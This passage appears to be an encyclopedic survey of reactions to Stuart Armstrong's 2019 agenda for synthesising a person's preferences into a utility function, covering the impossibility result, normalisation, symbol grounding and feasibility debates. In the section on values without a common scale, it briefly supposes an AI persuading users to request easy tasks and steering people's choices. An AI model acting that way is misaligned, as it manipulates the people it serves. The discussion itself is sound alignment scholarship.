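# Reception and critiques of Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for synthesising human preferences

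## What did Armstrong propose, and how was it first received?

In June 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published "Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function". The agenda belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Armstrong proposed to collect the many small and often conflicting preferences that one person, H, has at one moment and combine them into a single utility function. A utility function gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. An AI could then try to maximise this function, which Armstrong called U_H.

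Most of the debate took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers post work in progress and argue about it in the comments. Critics asked whether people have preferences definite enough to collect, and whether the plan was feasible or necessary.

### Why behaviour is not enough

The plan grew out of a negative result. Inverse reinforcement learning techniques infer the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. They usually assume that the agent pursues its reward well, or at least that its mistakes are random, but human mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that, without this assumption, an AI cannot work out both a person's reward and their irrationality from behaviour alone, even if it can predict everything the person will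 do.

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split the person into two parts. A reward function R scores each action in each situation, and a planner p turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and bias. The AI observes the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both parts from it. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the behaviour no matter which reward it receives.

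A woman who orders tea every morning and never coffee may like tea and choose well, like coffee and reliably pick the worse drink, or care about neither and order tea out of habit. In the paper's terms, a rational planner with reward R, an anti-rational planner with reward −R and an indifferent planner with zero reward all produce the same behaviour, so watching her for another year would not show which explanation is right. The resulting error could be serious. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that whatever the AI then does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

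Occam's razor, the usual way to choose among many explanations, favours the simplest, but it does not identify a person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Running a planner p on a reward R that together explain the behaviour reproduces that behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd pairs are close to this minimum complexity. One of them combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does (and 0 for everything else) with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward, which takes hardly more code than a description of the behaviour. Flipping the sign of both planner and reward also adds little code, so a person's reward cannot be distinguished from its exact opposite by simplicity.

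A sensible account of the person, by contrast, needs much more detail. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for a box of chocolates, and why the effect seems weaker for wine.

Some of these claims are firmer than others. The result about absurd pairs depends on a "reasonable" programming language, because one could always design a language in which the sensible answer is the shortest string. That the sensible account is more complex is a conjecture, supported by the qualitative observations that cultures differ over what counts as rational and that individuals change their minds about it when someone argues with them. The theorem that any reward fits any behaviour depends on neither the choice of language nor the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann presented the paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and they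 did not think the problem was hopeless. People judge one another's wants and lapses all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions, meaning choices about what counts as a preference that observation alone cannot settle.

### From mental models to a utility function

The agenda rests on one such assumption. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong said that people may lie about what they want, or act against it, but that their preferences at a given moment are whatever they model in their heads as the better option. He acknowledged that nothing in nature compels this definition. It gets around the impossibility result because mental models are features of the brain,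 not of behaviour. This also means that two people who behave identically in every situation could have different preferences.

The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison that a person makes within a mental model by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema would rather go with a friend than alone. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. Each partial preference also has a weight, based on how strongly the person feels.

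At any moment a person has only a few such comparisons in mind. Armstrong wanted to fill in the rest by working out how the person would answer hypothetical questions. These would be brief enough not to talk the person into a new opinion, since asking about a preference can create one. Answers about very strange situations would count for less.

The AI next has to solve symbol grounding for the person, which means working out what the symbols in these models refer to in the world. Under Armstrong's test, a pattern in the brain stands for "rich" to the extent that it helps predict facts about wealth. He did not think the AI needed a perfect match, because closely related ideas usually occur together in ordinary life and it hardly matters which one the symbol refers to.

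The next step is to generalise. Machine learning would group similar partial preferences and extend each group to all possible worlds, so that a fear of being mugged in one alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. The AI would then put the groups on a common scale, multiply each by its weight and add them up. By default, it would handle preferences about a person's own identity differently, such as wanting to believe only what is true. Because these are more fragile, Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute, the procedure combines them in a way that avoids losing too much on any one of them.

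Meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to combine them, then raise or lower the weights. *Full toy model for preference learning* gives the example of a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot has no view on whether a blegg is better on the belt or on the floor, and the default procedure fills the gap with strange values, even rating some positions on the belt as good. But the robot also has a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This outweighs the two preferences that concern only the belt and reduces their weights to zero, which removes the strange values. A weaker meta-preference, for treating bleggs and rubes alike, makes their treatment nearly the same.

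The toy model is a fair demonstration of the arithmetic but gives little evidence about the harder half of the plan, because Armstrong assumed that the robot's symbols were already grounded and that machine learning would correctly sort signal from noise. He told the Future of Life Institute that people tend to have strong opinions about how to combine the pieces, but that finding the pieces is more important.

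The procedure would correct H's factual mistakes but not H's character. If H wants to date someone only because H wrongly expects to end up happy and respected, then U_H would include happiness and respect but not the date. U_H is not meant to be an ideal, so a selfish person would get a selfish U_H.

Human preferences look nothing like a utility function, but Armstrong wanted to synthesise them into one, mainly for stability. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values for no gain, so any agent able to change its own mind has a reason to become more consistent. He argued in the interview that people will come under the same pressure as they gain more control over their own minds, so it would be safer to build something stable on purpose than to let human values drift until they settle somewhere. A commenter under the agenda agreed that alignment needs some formal synthesis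 of preferences but doubted that a utility function was the right form. A robot's willingness to accept correction, for example, is a property of how it makes decisions, and turning it into a score for states of the world takes several translations, each of which can introduce errors. But the commenter allowed that the translations might be what makes a goal stable.

### Adding up preferences that conflict

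Suppose H is choosing between a party, a film alone at the cinema, and an evening reading at home beside a flatmate. H wants both company and quiet, but the raw scores for these two preferences are on different scales. To make such scores comparable, Armstrong favours mean-max normalisation, which he used in *Toy model piece 2*. It sets the average outcome to 0 and the best outcome to 1, so each score becomes (score − average) ÷ (best − average). The average and best scores are 4 and 10 for company, and 3 and 6 for quiet.

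| Option | Company, raw | Company, normalised | Quiet, raw | Quiet, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 10 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cinema alone | 0 | −2/3 | 3 | 0 |
| Home with flatmate | 2 | −1/3 | 6 | 1 |

If company has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the party scores 2w − 1 and the evening at home scores 1 − 4w/3. These scores are equal at w = 0.6. The party scores highest when w is above 0.6, the evening at home scores highest when w is below 0.6, and the cinema never scores highest.

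The choice of scale matters. With equal weights, the party would win by 10 to 8 if H added the raw scores, but staying at home wins after mean-max normalisation. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* Armstrong discussed an alternative called min-max, which uses the gap between the best and worst outcomes and would move the tipping point to about 0.56 on these numbers. He preferred mean-max because a random policy would achieve the average and the best policy would achieve the maximum, and an agent's whole job is, in a sense, to move the world from the first to the second.

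The method also lets preferences against only a few outcomes strongly affect the result. Armstrong's example in *Toy model piece 2* has a hundred people, any number of whom may be smiling. One preference is for more smiles, and the other is against 95 or more people smiling at once, because that would be creepy. At equal weights the best world has 94 smiles, and this remains true even if the second preference has only about 0.4% of the first one's weight. Armstrong thought this acceptable, since a preference of that kind rules out very little. If both preferences are reversed, so that the first is for fewer smiles and the second is for at least 95 people smiling, the second needs almost twice the weight of the first to change which world is best.

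He later had doubts about the baseline, writing in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* that the "random policy" is not all that well defined. This matters in the evening example, where splitting the night at home into two options with identical scores, such as reading a novel and reading a magazine, changes both averages. The party now needs a weight of about 0.68 to win, although nothing about H or the party has changed.

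Armstrong's general answer to such worries was that the problems they raised would change the outcome without ruining it. In *Very different very adequate outcomes* he imagined an AI that maximises a mix of a person's preferences and pleasure. He argued that giving preferences anywhere from 5% to 95% of the weight would produce enormously different but acceptable futures. He thought only the extremes looked dangerous, because an AI that maximised pleasure alone would leave people happy but powerless, while one that maximised preferences alone might leave them miserable.

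A commenter called this too handwavy, arguing that if preferences were the right measure and cutting their weight to 5% halved how well they were satisfied, the loss would be as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. The respondent agreed that the original argument was handwavy but rejected the idea of a "right" measure. In the respondent's view, people are underdefined, so no mix of preferences is the true one, and what matters is that every preference has some influence on the future. This explains why Armstrong was relaxed about exact weights, but it gives no reason to put the safe range at 5% rather than 20%. The respondent conceded that the theory needed to set that threshold did not yet exist.

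### First reactions

Armstrong put the chance that this approach could produce a safe AI at 10% or a little more. He was 95% confident that some of the ideas would be very useful for other alignment methods. He saw many gaps in implementation but no large conceptual ones, though he cautioned that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference could have said the same about building AI in a summer.

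The post drew moderate attention. LessWrong's *Research agendas* page lists it under 17 June 2019 with 70 points and 26 comments, against 128 points for a 2018 FAQ on alignment researcher Paul Christiano's research agenda. The forum also "curated" the post, singling it out for wider reading. The curator praised it as a comprehensive and fairly accessible overview of Armstrong's earlier work but admitted to not having checked the technical material, so the notice endorses the writing more than the plan. In December 2019, a long review of the year's AI safety research, written for donors, called the agenda very interesting and recommended reading it with Charlie Steiner's response, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Steiner was sympathetic to the aim but doubted that the AI's concepts could be made to match human ones, and thought the plan relied too heavily on hand-designed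 parts.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Berkeley, summarised the agenda in issue 60 of his Alignment Newsletter. He described it as a search for an adequate representation of values, and therefore not as ambitious value learning, which tries to learn a definition of human values good enough for a superhuman AI to optimise safely. "Adequate" was Armstrong's own word, and it fits his indifference to exact weights. Yet Armstrong did want a powerful AI to be able to maximise U_H safely, even if U_H captured a person's values imperfectly. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he placed the agenda among the approaches that try to solve the whole alignment problem rather than just constrain an AI. Shah also noted that the agenda aimed at a full solution, and said that he would rather look into approaches that seemed more tractable.

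## Are human preferences definite enough to be found and grounded?

A commenter on the agenda disputed the idea that U_H represents values that already exist and that the AI only has to copy correctly. People are clusters of atoms, the commenter wrote, and have preferences only under some simplified description. In Armstrong's scheme, this description is part of the AI's model of the person, so U_H is too. Once designers have chosen the model and the learning procedure, there are no separate "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. It can only try to model people as they want to be modelled, which the commenter found counterintuitive but liberating.

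Armstrong replied that this was one reason he talked about synthesising or constructing U_H rather than learning it. The commenter worried that "humans don't have actual preferences" would be an awkward way to begin every explanation. Armstrong suggested a milder version, that people lack consistent preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

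These two wordings make different claims. If people have no preferences until someone models them, then partial preferences are as much a product of the model as U_H is. Armstrong did not claim this. Lucas Perry, who interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute, asked whether the location of a preference in the brain's activity was underdefined. Armstrong said it was not, because a person's concepts correspond to repeated experiences even when their edges are fuzzy. For example, he had no exact definition of a cinema, but he expected darkness and a projector, and an empty stretch of the Sahara was clearly much less of a cinema.

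Armstrong did think it was underdefined how these concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. He imagined that someone had bred a race of people who strongly want to be slaves but do not enjoy it. Objections to slavery usually assume coercion, and people usually enjoy what they want, so existing preferences conflict and nobody has a settled preference about this case. He told Perry that contradictions, changes of mind and manipulation were relatively easy to deal with, but that this problem was not.

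Armstrong would therefore find the pieces of a person's preferences in the brain but would have to construct much of the whole, which leaves no obvious test of whether the result, U_H, is right. The person's approval can't serve as the test, because he expected nearly everyone to reject any account of their preferences that a machine gave them. He proposed to judge U_H by a few broad standards outside the synthesis, such as whether it leads to disaster, and to try the procedure in toy environments. He acknowledged that this was odd, since those standards also come from human preferences.

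### What do mental symbols refer to?

Armstrong's answer to Perry assumes that symbol grounding can succeed. He tests it by checking whether a pattern of brain activity predicts the thing it supposedly refers to, such as a nearby rabbit. If a supposed "hunger" pattern appears only when someone is having sex, the label is wrong. In the agenda, Armstrong also warns against overfitting, because a researcher free to define very complicated brain variables could make one that matches an outside fact artificially well.

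Armstrong's procedure has to extend each preference to all possible worlds, which is easiest for preferences about things people can check. A commenter on the agenda valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one, and did not see how "standard machine learning techniques" could extend this preference. Armstrong answered that this was a problem of symbol grounding, not generalisation, and agreed that standard machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all". He added that it might not be necessary to extend every preference to all worlds before combining them.

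Moving the problem to symbol grounding does not solve it. Researchers can test the rabbit hypothesis because they can independently check whether a rabbit is in the room, but nobody has an independent test for consciousness. Suppose a pattern in H's brain becomes active around beings that talk, react to pain and have brains. It would predict all three features well, and the test could not show which of them it represents, because in H's experience they nearly always occur together. But a computer simulation of a person talks without having a biological brain, and a preference that covers all possible worlds has to rank worlds full of such simulations.

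One of Armstrong's two ways of handling concepts that break down like this uses the other ideas that normally accompany a concept, which he called its web of connotations. "Natural" means little in a world of advanced technology, but people who use the word often have "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting" in mind, and these extend better to such a world. Someone who likes natural food might accept them as substitutes, but someone who values conscious experience probably would not accept talking as a substitute, because they care about whether anyone is having the experience.

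Armstrong also suggested being cautious. Besides giving less weight to preferences about extreme situations, the procedure might count such ambiguous situations as slightly bad. He wanted to avoid futures where moral categories break down, because he thought large losses were more likely there than large gains. This may be sensible, but it still gives the AI no way to identify which systems are conscious. It could also be bad for someone who cares mainly about conscious experience, if most future minds turn out to be digital.

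The commenter suggested a different approach. People seem to extend concepts like this by doing philosophy, so if researchers understood what that involves, they might be able to teach it to AI. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses the broader question of whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" before they can trust AIs to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

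### The AI's side of the problem

Even if H's symbols are grounded, the AI's own symbols must also refer to the right things. Another commenter pointed out that U_H can affect the world only through the AI's model of reality, its body and its actions. When an AI learns to play a game, training provides part of this connection by tying its internal states to what it senses and does. Nothing similar guarantees that preferences from a human brain will make sense in the AI's model. The commenter also asked whether solving both grounding problems would make partial preferences unnecessary, since designers could then have the AI aim for what people mean by "human values". On Armstrong's view, that phrase is itself underdefined, so someone would still have to decide what it should mean.

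A commenter made the related complaint that Armstrong had not said what U_H takes as input. His papers generally use a Markov decision process, a standard model with a fixed set of states and actions, but the commenter asked what the states of the real world would be and whether they included the AI's own internal state. Other approaches can let an AI learn its model of the world as it goes along, but the commenter thought this would not work here because U_H is fixed from the start and needs something to be defined over. The agenda partly addresses this by making U_H depend on states of the world and of H, including their history, so that it can cover preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. But this describes the inputs in human terms, and the commenter wanted to know what they would be in the AI's terms.

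A commenter on a later post by Armstrong argued that the hardest step comes even earlier. The commenter imagined a program that takes a detailed physical simulation and lists the parts that behave roughly like agents, each with an approximate utility function and the range of conditions in which it holds. The program might never need to combine conflicting preferences, but the hard part would be deciding where an agent ends and its surroundings begin, and in what sense the agent has preferences at all. By the time researchers had worked that out, "preferences" might no longer be a useful intermediate idea.

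Armstrong also thought that finding the pieces was the more important half of his project, so he and the commenter disagree only about how to do it. He starts with a person and looks inside the brain for comparisons, while the commenter's program would have to find the agent as well. The Occam's razor result about behaviour does not directly rule out this program, because the program has access to the whole physical system. But its designers would still have to choose what counts as "roughly like an agent", which looks like another normative assumption.

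A commenter on Charlie Steiner's response to the agenda rejected preferences as the basic unit. The commenter argued that people have positive or negative feelings, or "valences", attached to mental actions, and that an observer can describe the results as if they were preferences. Someone replied that any talk of mental states is a convenient approximation to moving atoms, so the useful question is which approximation helps make an AI behave well. The commenter agreed that better neuroscience would help, but had not yet set out an alternative in enough detail to compare with Armstrong's.

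### Does better prediction lead to human concepts?

Steiner argued in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that even a sufficiently good predictor of people would not pick up their concepts without special effort. Human values appear only in a narrow zone of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics. An AI scored only on how well it predicts people, and given enough data and computing power, will be under pressure to use a lower level of description than the one at which values appear.

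Steiner considered whether language could prevent this. An AI might learn from both sensory data and human-written text, and designers could then pick out a concept by naming it. He thought this would fail in the limit of large resources, because the AI would come to encode the world differently from people and so apply their words differently to new cases. But he allowed that there might be some way to "cheat" in practice.

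A commenter asked why Steiner was so confident. The commenter valued a healthy body and a large population of happy people, and these values did not seem separate from biology or population statistics. The commenter argued that an AI that understood the lower level could express values in terms of it. Human brains encode things differently from one another, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn the values of its people reasonably well. The commenter saw the worry as really about generalisation, which machine learning researchers have to improve anyway, and added that an AI would not need to generalise perfectly if it could recognise unfamiliar situations and ask.

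Steiner replied that the level of description matters most in new situations. Today, the goals "stay healthy" and "keep these organs in this state" lead to much the same actions. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep their present organs would refuse. He accepted that people also diverge in strange cases, but he thought that the visitor succeeds by learning which concepts the locals use, and that many value learning schemes give the AI only a snippet of behaviour.

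He then separated three things that "generalise well" could mean for an AI trained on human answers to moral questions:

- The AI predicts more answers to the same sort of question. Steiner thought that most machine learning research was working on this.
- The AI predicts people's answers to questions unlike those in training. He compared this to learning to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then having to write 33.
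- The AI gives better answers than its teachers, as an agent might learn from human players and then beat them at Atari games.

Progress on familiar questions would not automatically produce the other two abilities. Steiner argued that the extra information must come from somewhere, usually from what designers already know. For example, the training method dropout helps image classifiers by favouring smooth boundaries between categories, which works because the real boundaries are usually smooth.

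The commenter answered that the AI could get some of this knowledge by transfer from other tasks and the rest by asking people. It would list every reasonable way to extend their answers, construct cases where these extensions differ, and ask about those cases until it was confident. Steiner doubted that people would answer such questions reliably, because they protect their self-image and contradict themselves. In the worst case, the AI would ask them its hardest questions and treat confident mistakes as strong evidence. He wanted the AI to model the person and treat preferences as objects in that model.

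Language models have since provided some evidence on the practical question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues noted in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that models trained to imitate human text seem to learn the roles that words play, and might approximate the meaning of many evaluative terms. The likely reason is that people write in human concepts, which a model has to use to predict what comes next. This fits the commenter's optimism better than Steiner's "no". This evidence does not settle what should happen when people disagree or have no answer.

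### Is a utility function the right kind of object?

Even if an AI had the right concepts, it might lose something by turning them into a utility function. The commenter who doubted that a utility function was the right form imagined a detector for corrigibility, a robot's willingness to accept correction. The detector would score decision processes, so designers would have to translate its scores before a utility function could use them. The commenter thought a robot with superhuman prediction might trace all the connections correctly, but a weaker one could make errors at each translation.

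Armstrong defended utility functions to the Future of Life Institute by arguing that they can express almost anything. A strict moral rule can be written as a function that gives 1 for obeying it and 0 for breaking it, and a function can even depend on the order in which a person encounters things. He conceded that such functions may lack the properties people usually expect of them. He had once built a different goal structure for an agent whose preferences depended on the order of its choices, but said he would never seriously suggest using it.

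Because of this flexibility, the utility format does little by itself to make preferences definite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may value apples more, but a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases explains it just as well. This ambiguity is less of a problem for Armstrong than for someone who infers rewards from behaviour, because he does not depend on purchases to find preferences.

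### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that an ordinary utility function always ranks one option above another or treats them as equal, while people sometimes do neither. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country with a risk of severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not regard the two as equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Citing experiments on incomplete preferences, they concluded that a utility function at best approximates what people prefer.

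The small improvement test is the usual way to distinguish a gap from a tie. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates it with a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. The student could join the Free French forces (A) or stay at home to care for his mother (B), and preferred neither. A+ is a version of A in which he contributes slightly more to the war, and he prefers it to A. If A and B were equal, he would also have to prefer A+ to B. He has no preference between A+ and B, so A and B are not equal.

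A utility function cannot reproduce this pattern. If U(A) = U(B) and U(A+) > U(A), then U(A+) > U(B). In the earlier example of H's evening, the party and home scored equally when company had a weight of 0.6, so an AI maximising U_H would send H to the party if it offered one better snack.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think preferences are the wrong place to start. A preference only ranks options, while values such as honesty, beauty or health give reasons for the ranking. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, compares the values where the situation allows, and then acts on the resulting order, which may leave some options unranked against each other. Armstrong's procedure also keeps different concerns separate at first, but it always ends with a single sum.

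Armstrong wanted a single function mainly for stability, but he also argued that people with inconsistent preferences lose things they value. Someone might trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and then maple pie for the mousse again. Incomplete preferences can also lead to losses. A person who has A+ might accept B, because she prefers neither, and then accept A for the same reason, ending up with something worse than A+. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following work by Thornley and Petersen, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, so she would refuse A after giving up A+.

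This is a strong reply to the claim that rational agents must fill every gap. It leaves Armstrong's other worry in place, though, because the rule makes the person's past offers matter, so choices will still depend on the order in which options appear. He would rather people decided explicitly whether order should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, by contrast, warn that an AI that fills the gaps may steer someone towards one career, for example, before that person has formed any preference about it.

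They suggest that AI systems could have complete preferences within a task and none between tasks. If an AI instead added up its rewards across all tasks, it would have a reason to persuade users to request easy ones. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps in preferences into AI systems at scale. They also accept that a list of comparisons alone would give little guidance in new situations, which is the problem Armstrong's generalisation step tries to solve.

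### Later replies and follow-ups

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected agree on. Wang objects that these standards can conflict in the same way. For instance, a system that allocates donated livers has to weigh fair access between regions against the total number of deaths, and its role does not determine how. Wang also criticises Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for treating incommensurability as "bounded rationality", a limit on how well people reason. That seems unfair, since they argue that a fully rational agent can have incomplete preferences.

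Wang's point about evidence applies more directly to Armstrong. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may prefer Lisbon, they may have picked arbitrarily, or they may have found the choice hard and then talked themselves into a preference. The choice alone is not enough to tell which. Armstrong's use of mental models could help distinguish the three cases, since they may differ inside the brain, but the difference would then be lost in a single U_H.

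Wang sketches a way for an AI to represent hard choices. The AI would contain several reward models with slightly different weights and would form a preference only when all of them ranked the options the same way. Suppose that any weight for company from 0.55 to 0.65 is acceptable to H. At 0.55, the evening at home scores about 0.27 and the party 0.10. At 0.65, the party scores 0.30 and the evening at home about 0.13. Because the models rank the options differently, the AI treats the choice as hard, and one better snack at the party does not change that. This would be a fairly small change to Armstrong's procedure, but someone would have to decide which weights are acceptable. Wang offers the idea as a conceptual exploration and does not test whether it is technically feasible.

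*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the objection with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, and anyone who tries to build one must weight the values arbitrarily, switch between conflicting orderings or leave something out. Armstrong could accept much of this, because he claimed only that U_H would be adequate and openly made some arbitrary choices. The disagreement is about whether those choices do serious harm, which does not follow from incompleteness alone.

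Other recent critics have mostly focused on current training methods. Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing a choice every time makes the data flawed from the start and can make a fully rational person look less than rational. It proposes letting people say that options are incomparable and giving the AI a list of separate payoffs instead of one number. Wang doubts that a survey could capture incomparability well, because respondents would have to distinguish it from indifference and from being unsure.

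*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) supports the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and adds that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that most alignment work, including inverse reinforcement learning, similarly assumes that one objective can represent a person's preferences and that its authority does not change over time. Armstrong's U_H describes a person at a particular moment, so he did not assume that preferences stay the same. But he wanted to stabilise them, and he told the Future of Life Institute that he had no full account of how people could then keep improving morally without their values simply drifting.

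## Is the plan feasible, and does it have to be done first?

Some of the main doubts about feasibility are older than the agenda. In late 2018 Rohin Shah began a sequence of Alignment Forum posts on value learning, by himself and other researchers. He planned to argue that ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong target.

The sequence starts with the easiest version of the problem. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could even put someone in a simulated world, with fake memories of their life, and watch what they did. Christiano similarly imagined having a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. His "easy goal inference problem" was to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He thought this problem was still wide open.

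The Occam's razor result explains part of the difficulty, since behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes. Christiano added that this matters most when an AI has to do better than people. An AI can match an expert by copying, but a perfect model of a city planner who underestimates traffic will underestimate traffic too. To improve on the planner, the AI needs to know which parts of the planner's behaviour are errors, and it can't learn that by predicting the behaviour more accurately. Christiano doubted that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He thought cognitive scientists might solve the problem one day, but would more likely find that it was not well defined.

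A wrong model of error can also lead to badly wrong conclusions about what someone wants. Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last possible day. They ran two inference algorithms on her choices. The first modelled her as rational apart from random noise. A rational person would write the paper at once or not at all, so after she had waited six days, this algorithm assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed all her choices to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value. The second algorithm allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

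In Steinhardt and Evans's other example, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that infers that the person enjoys boring work will be right on 99 days. One that infers the goal could be right on all 100, but it will score worse than the first if small errors elsewhere make it wrong on two days. Steinhardt and Evans accepted that finer details, such as how someone studies, might favour the true explanation. But they warned against relying on this, because simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammatical structure.

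### Does it help to aim only for "adequate"?

Armstrong's agenda starts from the first of these doubts, so that doubt is hardly an objection to it. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Shah listed looking inside the brain as one possible way around the impossibility result, and pointed readers to Armstrong's posts. He also mentioned an earlier proposal to aim for an adequate utility function instead of a perfect one. He declined to say how feasible any of these ideas were because they were still in development.

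The need for a model of mistakes still applies to Armstrong's agenda. He told the Future of Life Institute that his approach supplies one by treating a choice or statement as misleading when it differs from the person's mental model. He thought an AI could generalise better from this explanation than from a list of exceptions.

This would help with Alice, who presumably thinks a finished paper is better than an unfinished one. But every evening she also compares working with relaxing, and relaxing seems better. Both comparisons are partial preferences, so Armstrong's procedure would need her weights and meta-preferences to show that the second is a lapse. Alice's mental comparisons provide more evidence about which parts of her are mistaken, but they don't automatically answer Christiano's question.

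Aiming for adequacy also gives only limited protection against a wrong model. Armstrong was not very worried about small errors in the weights, but mistaking someone who wants to pass an exam for someone who loves boring work is a different kind of error. An AI that acted on it might give that person boring work forever.

Joar Skalse, who studied reward learning at Oxford, has tried to establish how much error is tolerable in a model of human behaviour used to infer rewards. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), he argued that if small errors in the model lead to large errors in the inferred reward, researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even very mild errors can have this effect. This supports Armstrong's decision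 not to rely on behaviour, but it doesn't show that mental models are safer, since their connection to values is also an assumption.

Skalse also pointed out that two reward functions can be almost identical numerically and still rank options in opposite orders. For example, one might assign 0.001 to tea and 0 to coffee, while the other assigns 0 to tea and 0.001 to coffee. Normalising the scores would expose this particular problem, but more generally, "close enough" needs a definition based on what happens when an AI optimises the function, and Armstrong had only an informal one.

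### The bitter lesson

Charlie Steiner had a different worry about feasibility. He liked Armstrong's plan more than most, but it still looked to him like a list of human-designed parts. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner gave the example of image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features by hand before much larger models with almost none did better. He compared Armstrong's plan to drawing the blueprint of a dam before learning how water and concrete behave.

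Steiner was especially wary of the meta-preferences, because people often describe how to reason about values in ways that would be disastrous for an AI to follow. If he didn't trust an AI, giving it more layers of this reasoning would make him trust it less.

In issue 60 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed with this critique and with Steiner's doubts about matching human concepts, but he put more weight on the bitter lesson. He was generally sceptical of approaches that impose a particular algorithm for synthesising a utility function. He also thought the task would be very hard, and cited an early commentator's remark, quoted in the agenda, about solving "at least 5 major open problems in philosophy" rigorously enough to write them in code. He still thought the problems behind the agenda were important and was glad to have them in one post.

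His deeper objection was that a utility function an AI can safely optimise is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He had already argued that it was not sufficient in practice, because an AI might act before it had finished learning the function, or meet new situations in which the function no longer applied. He also rejected the common argument for its necessity, that any sufficiently intelligent agent must maximise expected utility. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the argument does not show which systems people will build. They might instead build systems that follow human norms or accept correction.

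Armstrong responded to the bitter lesson in the Future of Life Institute interview by saying that it applies where researchers know what success looks like, such as winning a game or classifying an image correctly. In those cases, they can test whether a hand-designed rule helps. Nobody has the correct U_H to compare with, so researchers cannot use more data to tell whether a rule was good.

His example was regularisation, a technique that pushes a learning system towards simpler answers. Researchers can test strong and weak regularisation on image classification and keep whichever works better. When applied to preferences, however, strong regularisation might produce a simple account of a person that omits something they value, and nothing in the data would reveal the omission. Armstrong would therefore choose weak regularisation by hand. He described his constraints mainly as ways to avoid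 disasters like this, but admitted that they also included some of his own judgement.

This is a good defence of hand-made rules for combining preferences, but a weaker defence of the first half of the plan, where the AI has to find the preferences. Researchers can check whether a pattern in the brain predicts that a rabbit is nearby, so large models and more data should have their usual advantage there. Without a measure of success, it is also hard to tell whether the hand-made rules are good. Armstrong wanted to experiment with them and see where they went surprisingly wrong. He said that if human preferences turned out not to fit his logic, the method would have failed and more data would not fix it.

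A commenter on Steiner's post suggested that, under the alternative, a large model might represent a person's preferences in a form nobody can understand, which would make that person even less likely to accept them.

### Does every solution need these parts?

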